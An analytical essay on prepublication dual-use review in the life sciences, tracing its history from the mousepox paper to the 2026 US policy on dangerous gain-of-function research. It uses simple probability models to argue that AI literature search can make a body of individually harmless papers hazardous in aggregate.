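# Dual-use review when AI can read the whole scientific literature: single papers or the corpus?

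## What is prepublication dual-use review?

Prepublication dual-use review is the practice of checking, before a journal or preprint server publishes a scientific manuscript, whether somebody could use its contents to do serious harm. Most of it happens in the life sciences, because biologists who study how diseases spread or why vaccines fail sometimes produce results that would also interest someone who wanted to start an epidemic. It differs from ordinary peer review, in which other scientists judge whether the work is sound, since even excellent science can be dangerous.

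The phrase "dual use" comes from arms control, where it refers to technologies intended for civilian purposes that can also serve military ones (National Research Council, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, 2004). Biologists apply it to knowledge as much as to equipment. *Dual-use decision making*, an article on the ethics of the subject, locates the dilemma in "one and the same piece of research" that can serve good or bad ends. A great deal of biology is dual use in that sense, so officials needed a narrower term. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is life-science research whose results could be misapplied, with little or no modification, to cause serious harm. In *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015), the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall complained that the idea of dual use had never clearly marked off the research that needs extra scrutiny. The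 US government has since replaced its DURC policy (University of California, San Francisco, *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). The new policy, of July 2026, focuses on "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF) research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that security specialists should increasingly worry about biological information more than biological material. A laboratory cannot lock up a method that thousands of people have read the way it can lock up a vial.

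A preprint is a paper that its authors post on a public archive, such as bioRxiv or medRxiv, before peer review. The corpus is all published papers, preprints, datasets and code, considered together.

### The path of one manuscript

A virologist at an American university who wants to find out why a vaccine against a livestock disease is losing its effect would face review long before writing a manuscript. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), anyone who applies for federal money must decide whether the proposed work is, or could become, dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, and attest to the answer in writing. If the work is or could become DGOF research, the virologist and a university review committee with at least five expert members write a first analysis of its risks and benefits. The funding agency reads the attestation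 and looks for problems the applicant missed. If the agency is considering funding a proposal but has doubts about it, it sends the proposal to an independent board and decides after receiving the board's recommendation, which should come within 90 days where practicable.

Work that meets the DGOF definition gets no federal money. Borderline work can go ahead with altered experiments and a plan to limit the risks, and that plan may require the virologist to warn journal publishers before submitting anything. An applicant who answers "no" may never deal with the board, although the board may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write the guidance that puts this system into practice, and federal funding for potential DGOF research stays suspended until the guidance and the review bodies exist.

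If the virologist gets the grant, the university's committee reviews the project again at least once a year. If the work strays into the forbidden class, the virologist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Some universities also review the finished manuscript. *Highly Pathogenic H5 Influenza Viruses Isolated between 2016 and 2017*, a study of bird flu in Vietnamese live markets, carries a note that a University of Wisconsin–Madison subcommittee reviewed the manuscript and concluded that the studies did not meet the criteria for DURC. A university can clear a paper this way or ask its author for changes. Federal officials expect universities to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, which gives a committee some grounds to ask for cuts.

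The virologist may next post the paper on a preprint server, whose screeners can accept or reject it. Once it is posted, anyone can download it, and a journal cannot later recall those copies. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) records a workshop at which the philosopher Alex John London listed other outlets that computational biologists use to share results, including code repositories, data portals, conference talks, blogs and social media.

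The paper then goes to the journal, whose editor has more discretion than anyone else in the process. If the journal asks, the virologist describes in the cover letter what precautions the laboratory took and whether the university's committee has reviewed the work. Federal officials suggest that editors consider a stricter review for papers of this kind but do not require one. Valda Vinson of the journal *Science* told the National Academies workshop that journals "don't really have a good general solution" and that editors handle biosecurity cases individually, typically consulting several experts when a case is borderline.

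An editor can publish the paper as it stands, publish it with a commentary on the risks, ask for changes, leave out a detail or refuse it. Leaving out a detail can hinder research on countermeasures. In 2013 the discoverers of what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin got a journal's permission to withhold its genetic sequence, because no antitoxin for it existed. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also severely limited how many groups could work on an antitoxin. When other laboratories finally received the strain, their results contradicted the original findings about how different the toxin was and whether existing antitoxins worked against it.

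The review is over by the time databases index the published paper, repositories store its full text and data, and readers save copies to their hard drives.

Review is most powerful at the start, when nobody yet knows the results. A funder can stop an experiment by withholding the money. An editor can see the results but can refuse the paper only for one journal, and the author can submit it to another, perhaps in another country. U.S. Government policy strongly encourages institutions that receive no federal money to adopt equivalent checks, but does not require them to.

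### How the practice arose

For most of the twentieth century, the scientists who had to think about secrecy were physicists. Since 1985, American policy has been to keep the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and to classify whatever the government needs to control. Few biologists dealt with that system. The National Research Council committee observed that most had lost all contact with the security community since the United States gave up its offensive biological weapons program in 1969.

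A pest-control study changed this. Australian researchers wanted a virus that would make wild mice infertile. They altered mousepox, which is harmless to people but related to smallpox, and found to their surprise that the altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. The worry was that somebody might try the same thing with smallpox. The researchers asked colleagues whether they should submit the work, then sent it to the *Journal of Virology* in July 2000. Neither reviewers nor editors raised any concern about misuse, and the paper appeared in February 2001. After an outcry, the editor-in-chief reviewed the decision to publish and stood by it.

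Opinion on the paper was divided and still is. Lewis and colleagues report that some critics thought the information presented only a danger to society, while other experts thought the paper had done a service by showing that a vaccine alone might not be enough, which prompted work on drugs against smallpox. Another group at the Australians' own institution held that nobody should have attempted the experiment because its result was predictable. The National Research Council committee sided with publication, mainly because the paper contained little technical information that a specialist could not already find. The Australians had built on published experiments with a related virus, and their techniques had appeared in many places. The committee applied a marginal test, which judges a paper by what it adds to what is already public.

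The September 11 attacks came later in 2001, followed by the anthrax letters, which infected 22 people and killed five. Politicians began to take an interest in journals. When researchers reported in *Science* that they had built poliovirus from synthetic DNA, a member of Congress introduced a resolution criticizing the publication. It did not pass, but editors had reason to think that legislators might act if journals did not. In January 2003 the National Academy of Sciences held a one-day workshop on the problem in Washington, and the next day a smaller group of editors, scientists and officials met to draft a response. Park's *New standards for publication of sensitive research* reported that the response was released at a scientific meeting in Denver on February 15. According to Hagmann's *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research*, some observers saw it as an attempt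 to pre-empt heavy-handed regulation.

The Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003) has 32 signatories, including the editors of *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* and two scientists whose own papers had caused alarm, one of them the leader of the poliovirus work. They agreed that some information is too dangerous to publish, but admitted that they could not "capture it with lists or definitions". They wrote that if an editor concludes that the potential harm outweighs the potential benefit, "the paper should be modified, or not be published". They also insisted that papers must contain enough detail for others to repeat the work. They did not explain how an editor should reconcile the two demands, and left each journal to design its own procedure.

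The list that the editors could not write came from the National Research Council the following year. Its committee, under the geneticist Gerald Fink, who had also signed the editors' statement, named seven classes of "experiments of concern". They were experiments that would:

1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
2. make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
3. make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
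4. make a pathogen spread more easily;
5. change the range of species that a pathogen can infect;
6. help an agent escape diagnosis or detection;
7. enable someone to turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

The seven outcomes that define DGOF research in 2026 overlap with much of this list. The National Research Council committee designed a staged review around the list. A researcher would state on a form whether a project fell into one of the classes. The university's biosafety committee, a local body that already reviewed genetic engineering, would look at the project first and send hard cases to a national committee. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to strengthen the role of these local committees. The National Research Council committee wanted checking to begin early because, by the time a paper reaches a journal, its authors have often described the work to colleagues and at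 conferences. It opposed any government control at the publication stage and argued that journals should govern themselves, because vague official categories of "sensitive" research would frighten scientists away from the biodefense work that the country needed.

Its other main proposal was a standing board where scientists and security experts could meet. On March 4, 2004, the US Department of Health and Human Services announced the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which would have up to 25 voting members and advise every federal agency that conducts or supports life-science research (HHS, 2004). The board first met in the summer of 2005 and had a manuscript to consider within months. *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (Shea, 2007), a briefing for Congress, describes what appears to be the first time a health secretary consulted the board before a paper was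 published. The paper reported the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. The members agreed unanimously that the benefit of publishing outweighed the risk, and asked only that an editorial on biosecurity accompany the article. They later advised on harder cases, most notably the dispute over two H5N1 bird flu papers that began in 2011.

The board has since shrunk to five voting members, according to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page. The page also lists a charter filed in April 2024, which lapses after two years unless renewed, and no meeting since November 2024.

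### Why the single paper?

All of these people judged one piece of research at a time. The quarrel over mousepox was about whether one paper should have been published. The editors' remedy was to modify or reject "the paper". The Fink committee sorted experiments into classes, but a researcher would fill in the form for one project at a time, and the committee expected the new board to give advice about "particular manuscripts". The board's charter gave it the task of reviewing specific experiments. An NSABB working group drafted tools for assessing how scientists communicate risky results, and it meant them for individual abstracts, posters, seminars or manuscripts, and only a small share of those. The Fink committee came closest to a wider view when it suggested that a board familiar with unpublished manuscripts could give the government early warning of new dangers. The purpose was still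 to prepare countermeasures, and nobody was to assess the published papers as a whole.

Reviewing one manuscript at a time was sensible because a manuscript has authors who can answer questions and an editor who can reject it before publication. The corpus has neither, and it was too big for anyone to read. According to figures that the National Research Council committee took from Medline, an index of medical journals, the peer-reviewed biomedical literature grew by 491,620 articles in 2001, or about 1,350 a day. To find something dangerous in it, a person had to know which few papers mattered, understand the methods in each, notice where they disagreed and fill in what their authors had left out. A reasonable guess is that this would have taken an expert months. The committee knew that people in many countries could do it, but most of them had other work to do, and a would-be attacker without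 training could not easily draw on their skill. Lewis and colleagues compare the information to a puzzle in which one piece is less hazardous the more of the other pieces remain unknown, and a piece published among half a million articles a year was nearly unknown to an amateur.

AI systems can now search the scientific literature and combine findings from different papers, so papers that each pass review may together reveal information that none of them reveals alone. Does it still make sense to review papers one at a time? If not, what should reviewers examine instead, and who has the power to act on what they find?

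## How do journals and preprint servers screen papers now, and what does the screening catch?

Before an editor can weigh a paper's benefits against its dangers, someone has to notice that it might be dangerous. Journals rely on different combinations of authors, peer reviewers and their own staff to flag such papers.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) has one of the better documented systems. Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023) report in *Biorisk Management Case Study* that people at the society's journals check manuscripts by hand against questions about dual-use potential. If a manuscript raises concern, the editor-in-chief looks at it and may pass it to a committee that includes current and former members of the NSABB. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told the National Academies workshop that ASM had created its Responsible Publications Committee after the H5N1 dispute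 so that experts from varied backgrounds could discuss such papers in depth. Referees can also raise concerns. An old account in Science Editor, a magazine for journal editors, described an ASM review form with a box that referees could tick to alert the editor. A checklist that ASM gives its editors links to a form for biosafety and biosecurity concerns and to the federal list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins that American laboratories may hold only under government regulation.

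According to the same article in Science Editor, *Science* and *PNAS* started their screening by asking authors whether their work might be DURC and warning them that editors might consult security experts. Smaller journals began screening later. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, *Environmental Health Perspectives* began evaluating papers for dual-use potential in 2009, and in February 2010 it told authors that its editors would seek expert advice if they had concerns.

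Springer, which belongs to the same group as the *Nature* journals, has a policy page called *Dual Use Research of Concern*, which covers information that somebody could directly misapply to threaten public health, safety, security, crops, animals or the environment. Springer will publish such information only if the benefit to researchers, society or public health outweighs the risk. Its editors may take expert advice, and may send a manuscript to referees who assess only the dual-use risk. Springer also reserves the right to correct, retract or remove a paper after publication, and removal would at least stop new readers from finding it on the publisher's site.

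Some publishers have tried to make it routine for authors to declare dual-use research. In 2019, a group of life-science journals piloted the MDAR checklist, a form for reporting materials, design and analysis. It has an entry for research that falls under dual-use rules, where the author names the authority that approved the work. An author who does not know the rules apply will leave the entry blank.

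Imperiale told the workshop that, like most biologists, he had not heard of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, until he joined the NSABB. He also said that most reviewers do not really know what to worry about. In September 2025 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together major journal publishers, editors and a preprint publisher to compare their screening methods. According to WHO's report of the meeting, *Governance of dual-use research*, the participants use author declarations, expert review and some procedure for escalating hard cases. Their definitions of dual-use research differ, so one journal may flag a paper that another would treat as ordinary. They wanted more consistent assessments and more expertise in emerging fields.

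### How reviewers judge a flagged paper

Expert reviewers can disagree about what is safe to publish. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, told the National Academies workshop about a report his company drafted with Microsoft on a weakness in the screening of DNA orders. Before publication, the draft went through long discussions about what was safe to reveal, and reviewers' opinions varied widely with their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers could have outsized influence, since a paper tends to lose information until every reviewer is satisfied. Diggans pointed out that nobody could settle such disagreements by experiment, because that would mean making the proteins and testing whether they worked as weapons.

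Nick Sofroniew had a better experience at EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds AI models of proteins. The outside experts whom the company consulted before releasing a model agreed fairly easily. Sofroniew thought this might be because the company had asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks and leave imagined ones aside. These are only two cases, one involving a model and the other a report, but they suggest that a journal's verdict may depend a good deal on how it words the question to its referees. Asking only about immediate risks will also tend to leave out harms that depend on a later paper or a better search tool.

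### Preprint servers, repositories and personal websites

Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press told the National Academies workshop that bioRxiv and medRxiv screen submissions for potentially dangerous material and, much like ASM, escalate the review as the risk rises. He also said that preprint servers evaluate papers far more loosely than clinical journals do and need more resources. "We need a process for knowing what is something we should worry about," he said. An earlier article, *Preprinting Microbiology* (2017), urged servers to adopt policies on dual-use research and make them public.

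The main attraction of a preprint is speed, so screeners usually have days for a paper, while a journal may take months. They also work without referees' reports, because servers post papers before peer review. On arXiv, where most machine-learning papers appear, volunteer moderators mainly check that a submission is scholarly and belongs in the subject category its author chose. Researchers have begun to test whether software could do some of the biosecurity screening on bioRxiv.

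The order of these checks weakens the system more than any single rule in it. A virologist can post a manuscript on bioRxiv one day and send it to a journal the next. If a committee such as ASM's then spends a month reviewing it carefully and decides that one paragraph should be removed, that paragraph has already been public for a month, and the server will normally keep the first version available beside later ones.

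Even fewer people may check data and software. Dryad, a repository for research data from all disciplines, has human curators who check every submission for sensitive or private data and send authors to a more restricted repository if Dryad decides against publication. Jennifer Gibson, who represented Dryad at the National Academies workshop, said that no other general repository reviews what it publishes. Anthony Gitter, a computational biologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the workshop that developers of biological AI models can release code, datasets and model weights (the numbers that a model has learned in training) at any stage and on almost any platform. Many of these developers, he said, have no interest in publications and have "completely sidestepped this entire process." A journal can do little about a model that its developer has already posted on a personal website.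 The publishers who met at WHO also listed alternative publication routes as a vulnerability and called for better management of sensitive data and code.

### How many papers do journals stop?

Screening stops very few papers. According to Gordon and colleagues, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns by February 2023, though it had published some with accompanying editorials. Imperiale said in 2025 that ASM had still rejected nothing on biosafety or biosecurity grounds, but had asked authors to change their manuscripts. The two accounts are compatible if those changes added or reworded text rather than removing it. Neither account shows how well the screening works, because ASM could have flagged a thousand papers or only five before rejecting none.

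Other writers describe the same leniency across the field. *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* (2020) found biosecurity review inadequate protection against misuse of virus genome sequences, partly because journals and reviewers hardly ever reject a submission on biosecurity grounds. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (2021) reviewed the famous disputes, including those over the 1918 influenza virus, H5N1 and the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. In each, the editors, the journal's committee or an outside body such as the NSABB eventually favored publication.

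The H5N1 bird flu papers came closest to being published with details withheld. In 2011 two groups submitted manuscripts on viruses they had altered to spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in influenza research. The NSABB first recommended that the journals leave out certain details and give them only to people with a need to know. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2014) explains that this was hard to do because one of the laboratories was in the Netherlands, one of the journals was international, and no authority was both able and willing to decide who should receive the missing details. A panel convened by the WHO supported full publication. After the authors revised both manuscripts, the board recommended publishing them, and the information about mutations that it had wanted to withhold became public.

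*A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) attributes the pattern partly to the federal directive of 1985, which offers no option between open publication and classification. Officials could hardly classify work that scientists had already done in an unclassified laboratory. Editors who received a worrying paper therefore almost always published it in full, usually after asking the authors for more detail about their safety measures, and often with an editorial on its scientific value. But the directive cannot be the whole explanation, because it binds federal agencies, and a private journal can cut whatever it likes. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* mentions several times when editors persuaded authors to redact or modify details, and the botulinum toxin paper of 2013 appeared without its genetic sequence. Editors seem to have preferred full publication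 in most cases because they thought it better for science.

The best-known survey of journals is about fifteen years old. As *One Study, Two Paths* reports, the bioethicist David Resnik and colleagues at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences asked a random sample of 400 life-science journals whether they had a policy on dual-use manuscripts. Of the 155 that replied, 12 (7.7%) had a written policy, and nine (5.8%) had reviewed a dual-use study in the previous five years. Editors without a policy had less reason to answer, so the true share with one may have been lower. If none of the journals that didn't reply had a policy, the share would have been 3%. More journals have adopted policies since, but *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* reported in 2021 that most still had no written policy.

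In the survey's written comments, one editor reported having handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term "dual use." Another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. If editors like these answered the question about past cases, the figure of nine journals reflects only the dual-use papers that editors recognized, and nobody knows how many they missed.

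Screening flags few manuscripts and stops almost none. Dangerous manuscripts may be rare, because funders and universities stop the worst projects early and sensible scientists leave out alarming details before they submit. In that case, an editor who refuses nothing may be doing the job properly. Or dangerous manuscripts may arrive and pass because nobody sees the problem. The counts of flagged and refused papers can't show which explanation is right. Finding out would require experts to check a large sample of published papers for dual-use content and compare the results with what the journals flagged at the time. The reviewers themselves have rarely helped settle the question. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014) observed that hardly anyone had explained in public how dual-use reviews worked in practice, even after expert bodies had called for them and British funders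 had adopted them for grant applications.

### American rules from 2012 to 2026

Journals have borrowed much of their vocabulary from the US government, which has rewritten its rules several times. A 2012 policy required federal agencies to look for dual use research of concern (DURC) in the projects they funded, and a 2014 policy extended the duty to universities. Under both policies, a project needed extra oversight if it used one of fifteen listed pathogens or toxins and fell into one of seven listed classes of experiment. Separate guidance in 2017 covered pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

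An editor or university official with no training in security can check the name of a virus against a list in a minute. But the list of fifteen agents included neither mousepox nor horsepox, and research on both led to famous disputes.

In May 2024 the White House science office announced a replacement for these documents. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the new policy would send more studies to special review, but was narrower than a proposal officials had floated the year before. On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federally funded research that might count as DGOF work and told officials to write a different policy. Two days later the National Institutes of Health announced its first steps in its *Implementation Update* (2025). That July, ASM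 (2025) wrote to the agency's director on behalf of 40 organizations, alarmed that the agency had suspended dozens of grants, including some for research long regarded as essential to public health.

The policy that followed is dated July 20, 2026, and replaces the documents of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Its drafters describe it as a shift from lists to risk. It covers research with any biological agent that could produce one of the seven outcomes that define DGOF research and could have serious consequences for society. UCLA (2026) told its scientists that the policy, as issued, applies to all biological agents used in life-science research.

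The deadlines in the U.S. Government policy are unclear. An early section gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance on how to apply the policy, but a later section gives them 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day period. The government approved the policy on July 20 and released it on July 28. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counts from the release, but CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from the University of Minnesota, gives mid-November for implementation, which fits 120 days from July 20.

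| Step | Days allowed | Counting from July 20 | Counting from July 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies set up the independent review board | 90 | October 18, 2026 | October 26, 2026 |
| Agencies issue guidance to research institutions | 120 | November 17, 2026 | November 25, 2026 |
| Agencies issue guidance specific to their own missions | 180 | January 16, 2027 | January 24, 2027 |
| Universities set up their review committees | 180 | January 16, 2027 | January 24, 2027 |

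The difference matters to laboratories that are waiting to restart suspended work.

### What the 2026 policy requires of publishers

The U.S. Government policy requires nothing of journals or preprint servers. It applies only to scientists who receive or apply for federal money, the institutions that receive it and the agencies that pay it out.

A single paragraph, headed "Research Publication," deals with the manuscript. If a publication outlet advises authors to identify "covered research details" in their cover letters, they must describe their precautions, any steps the funder required to limit information risks, and the status of the university committee's review. Authors whose outlet does not ask need not disclose anything, unless the funder has made early disclosure to publishers a condition of the grant. The definitions omit "covered research," so an editor who wanted to use the phrase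 would have to guess its scope. A preprint server that takes submissions through a web form, with no cover letter, would have to devise its own way of asking.

The rest of the paragraph contains only suggestions. Outlets "should consider" establishing review procedures for potential DGOF research, and editors "could consider" stricter review for a manuscript that describes it. The policy provides no criteria for that review, no expert body for editors to consult, and no way for journals to report what they find. It also doesn't fix a problem that Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had complained about at the National Academies workshop a year earlier, that his laboratory had clear guidelines for doing research safely but less clear ones for sharing the results.

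Elsewhere, the policy requires scientists who apply for funding to consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks as well as biological ones, and its drafters note that serious consequences could include an information hazard. Scientists must also check a project against the policy's definitions throughout, but no clause requires a separate check of the finished manuscript.

The White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences research mostly exempts purely computational work. It applies if a scientist plans to create or modify a dangerous agent in the laboratory based on computational work. It does not prohibit building models and software, or using them to design novel biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on a government list of concerns is involved. A scientist who used AI to combine the findings of two hundred published papers, but did no laboratory work, would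 fall outside the ban. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI overlap. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* compares the policy's restraint with the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the administration warned that AI could give malicious people new ways to synthesize pathogens.

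### The argument over the 2026 policy

The government argues that some experiments are too dangerous to fund, whatever they might teach. In a joint statement with other officials, HHS said that scientific progress "must never come at the expense of public safety or national security," and promised continued support for research on vaccines, treatments and diagnostics. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. He also asked scientists to weigh the benefits and risks of every experiment, whether or not it meets a high-risk definition. In a newspaper article quoted by Nextgov, he said the government would hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting risky work.

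ASM (2026) replied the next day that it supported robust oversight, but that the definitions were broad, the penalties high, and the line between DGOF research and potential DGOF research ambiguous. It expected the ban to leave the country less prepared for infectious disease. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, was milder in comments to CIDRAP. He saw the policy as a step toward holding the rest of the world to American standards, but wanted the government to invest in safe facilities and training at home instead of prohibiting the research.

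Some advocates of tighter control over risky pathogen research were also uneasy. One longtime advocate, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, said that the ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thought the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research.

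The text supports the complaint about ambiguity. Research counts as DGOF, and gets no federal money, if it has a "substantial risk" of producing one of the seven outcomes. It counts as potential DGOF, and can go to the review board, if it "could potentially" produce one. The drafters explain that a potential outcome is one experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood," but they do not say when that likelihood becomes a substantial risk. A scientist who misjudges which category applies can lose federal funding for up to five years.

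Abandoning the lists was still probably right. The old list would not have covered the mousepox experiment, but under the new definitions its result, a virus that killed vaccinated animals, would at least raise the question of whether the work is covered. However, every decision now needs judgment, and Diggans's experience with his reviewers suggests that people will judge differently. The university committee can question the scientist and, once the funder's guidance exists, consult it, while a journal editor has the manuscript and perhaps a cover letter. Authors may also become more guarded, since anyone who describes special precautions to an editor is admitting that the work might be of the kind the government has restricted.

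### Nobody has to look at earlier papers

Springer's criterion and the federal definitions apply to one piece of work. Springer's editors consider what somebody could do with the information in a manuscript, while a university committee considers what a project seeks, achieves or might produce. Neither the criterion nor the policy requires anyone to find out what other laboratories have published and consider what a reader could do with all of it.

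When earlier papers come up in review, they usually count as a reason to publish. Under the marginal test, an editor who learns that a method is already public can conclude that describing it again adds little danger. The National Research Council committee reasoned this way about mousepox. This reasoning is sound if each paper stands alone, but it works badly if the new paper supplies the one step the older ones lacked, because the editor will have counted those older papers in favor of publishing.

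No one, including the author, referees and editor, has to reassess a paper's risks after it is published. Feilim Mac Gabhann of *PLOS Computational Biology* warned the National Academies workshop that information that seemed low-risk when published can become dangerous because of later developments. Under the federal policy, a university committee reviews a risky project at least once a year while the grant lasts, and officials must review the policy itself at least every four years, but published papers have no such schedule. Springer could remove a paper that had become dangerous, but only if someone noticed the danger.

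## How can a literature be hazardous when no paper in it is?

Suppose that producing some harmful result takes five pieces of information, A to E, each published in a different paper, and that nobody can do anything dangerous with fewer than all five. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose also that a searcher has the same chance of finding each of the five pieces, and that finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding another. The chance of finding all five is then the chance for one piece raised to the fifth power. If the chance for each piece is 0.3, the chance of finding the whole set is 0.3^5, or about 0.0024, which is roughly one attempt in 400. If a better search tool raises the chance for each piece to 0.9 while the papers stay the same, the chance of finding all five rises to 0.9^5, or about 0.59. Tripling the chance of finding each piece therefore makes the searcher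 243 times as likely to find the whole set.

An editor who reread the five papers after the tool came out would find them unchanged and see no reason to reverse any decision. But the danger depends partly on what readers can do, so it can grow even when nobody publishes anything new.

The size of the jump depends on how many pieces the information is split into. With two pieces instead of five, the better tool makes success nine times as likely, and with ten pieces about 59,000 times. Better search therefore helps most with results whose ingredients are scattered across many papers, and those are the results that reviewers of single papers had the least reason to worry about. Scientists use the same fact for good purposes in literature-based discovery, which looks for useful links between papers nobody has read together.

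The model covers only finding the five pieces. A searcher must also realize that they belong together, and then needs materials, equipment and practice. Experiments are needed to determine whether AI raises anyone's chances from 0.3 to 0.9, or by much less.

### What withholding one paper achieves

Scientists often publish the same finding more than once. Suppose a sixth paper repeats piece E, so a searcher misses E only if they miss both papers. A searcher with a 0.3 chance of finding each paper now finds E with probability 0.51, and one with a 0.9 chance finds it with probability 0.99. The table shows the chance of finding all five pieces before and after an editor withholds one of the two papers on E.

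| | Weak search (0.3 per paper) | Strong search (0.9 per paper) |
|---|---|---|
| Both papers on E are public | 0.0041 | 0.65 |
| An editor withholds one of them | 0.0024 | 0.59 |
| Relative reduction | 41% | 9% |
| Absolute reduction | 0.0017 | 0.059 |

Withholding the paper stops about 35 times as many people when search is strong as when it is weak. If a thousand people tried, it would stop about 59 with strong search and fewer than two with weak search. Measured as a percentage of those who would otherwise succeed, though, withholding has become nearly pointless, because a strong searcher who loses one source will almost always find the other. An editor who removes the paper therefore can't claim to have secured the information.

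The absolute reduction is the better guide to whether withholding is worthwhile, because it measures how much harm an editor prevents, and withholding the paper sets science back about equally in both cases. The benefit peaks when the chance of finding each paper is about 0.83, then falls. At 0.99 the reduction is less than 0.01, and withholding the second paper would make no difference to a perfect searcher.

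But if only one paper contains E, an editor who withholds it reduces the chance of success to zero, unless the searcher can work E out some other way. Without withholding, that chance would be 0.0024 with weak search and 0.59 with strong search. So as search improves, reviewers gain more by protecting a piece that has only one source, and eventually gain almost nothing by protecting one that has several. An editor has to know what the rest of the literature contains to tell which kind of piece a paper has.

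### When the searches are not independent

The figure of 243 assumes that each search is independent, but real searches are not, partly because people differ in skill. Suppose a quarter of searchers are experts with a 0.9 chance of finding each piece and the rest are novices with a 0.1 chance. The average chance is still 0.3, but the experts find the whole set 59% of the time, so about 15% of all searchers succeed, which is about sixty times the rate in the simple model.

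If a tool then makes the novices as good as the experts, overall success only quadruples, from 0.15 to 0.59. The experts gain nothing, while a novice's chance rises from 1 in 100,000 to better than even. The simple model therefore exaggerates the change for a population that already includes skilled people, and it doesn't show that nearly all of the change occurs among the people who were least skilled.

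Papers also cite one another. If the paper on A cites the papers on B and C, a searcher who finds A will probably find all three. In the extreme case, a searcher finds either every piece or none, and the better tool only triples the chance of success, as it does for a single piece. The opposite can happen when the pieces belong to different disciplines. A searcher who knows the vocabulary of virology may be less likely to know that of aerosol engineering, so the original chance of finding everything may be well below 0.0024. Software that handles both vocabularies would then improve the odds by more than the simple model predicts.

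Duplicates can be linked too. If the two papers on E use the same keywords, a searcher who finds one will usually find the other. The 41% reduction from withholding one of them then shrinks toward zero, even when search is weak.

### Which of the five papers is dangerous?

Suppose the five papers come out over ten years in alphabetical order, and a reviewer applies the marginal test to each. Papers A through D don't give anyone a complete capability. Paper E completes the set, so under the test it adds the whole capability. If the papers had come out in reverse order with the same text, E would have counted as harmless and A as dangerous.

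The reviewers of the first four papers answer the marginal test correctly, but the test doesn't cover what a later paper might complete. The reviewer of E should refuse it, but a reviewer who doesn't know the other four papers, or doesn't see that they fit together, will see only a modest paper and pass it like the rest.

A more careful reviewer might count partial progress. Suppose someone who finds every published piece has a one-in-ten chance of working out each piece that is still missing. Before any of the papers appear, that person's chance of having all five pieces is 1 in 100,000, and each publication multiplies it by ten. But A raises the chance by only 0.00009, while E raises it by 0.9, so a reviewer who measures absolute increases will still readily approve A.

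The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a method from game theory for dividing responsibility regardless of the order of events. It averages what each paper would have added across every order in which the papers could have appeared. Five papers can appear in 120 orders, and each paper comes last, completing the set, in 24 of them, so each bears a fifth of the responsibility.

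The shares of responsibility change if a sixth paper repeats E. Either paper on E then completes the set only if it comes fifth and its duplicate comes sixth, which happens in one in thirty of the possible orders. Each paper on E therefore gets 1/30 of the responsibility, and A, B, C and D get 7/30 each. The share is seven times as large for a paper that is the only source of its piece as for one with a duplicate, which fits the earlier result about where withholding does the most good.

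This division is fairer than the one the marginal test gives, but it is of little use to an editor. Nobody can calculate it without knowing which papers make up the set. An editor who receives E cannot withdraw the other four, so refusing E would avert the whole harm even though its share of the blame is only a fifth. The marginal test is still the right one for deciding whether to publish a particular manuscript. It goes wrong because reviewers don't know enough about the literature to apply it, and because it leaves out what a paper makes possible later.

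### Is it a defense that the material is already public?

Authors often answer a security objection by saying that everything in the paper is already public. The model supports this answer when a paper merely repeats E, especially if search is strong. The duplicate then raises the chance of finding the whole set by only 10%, compared with 70% if search is weak.

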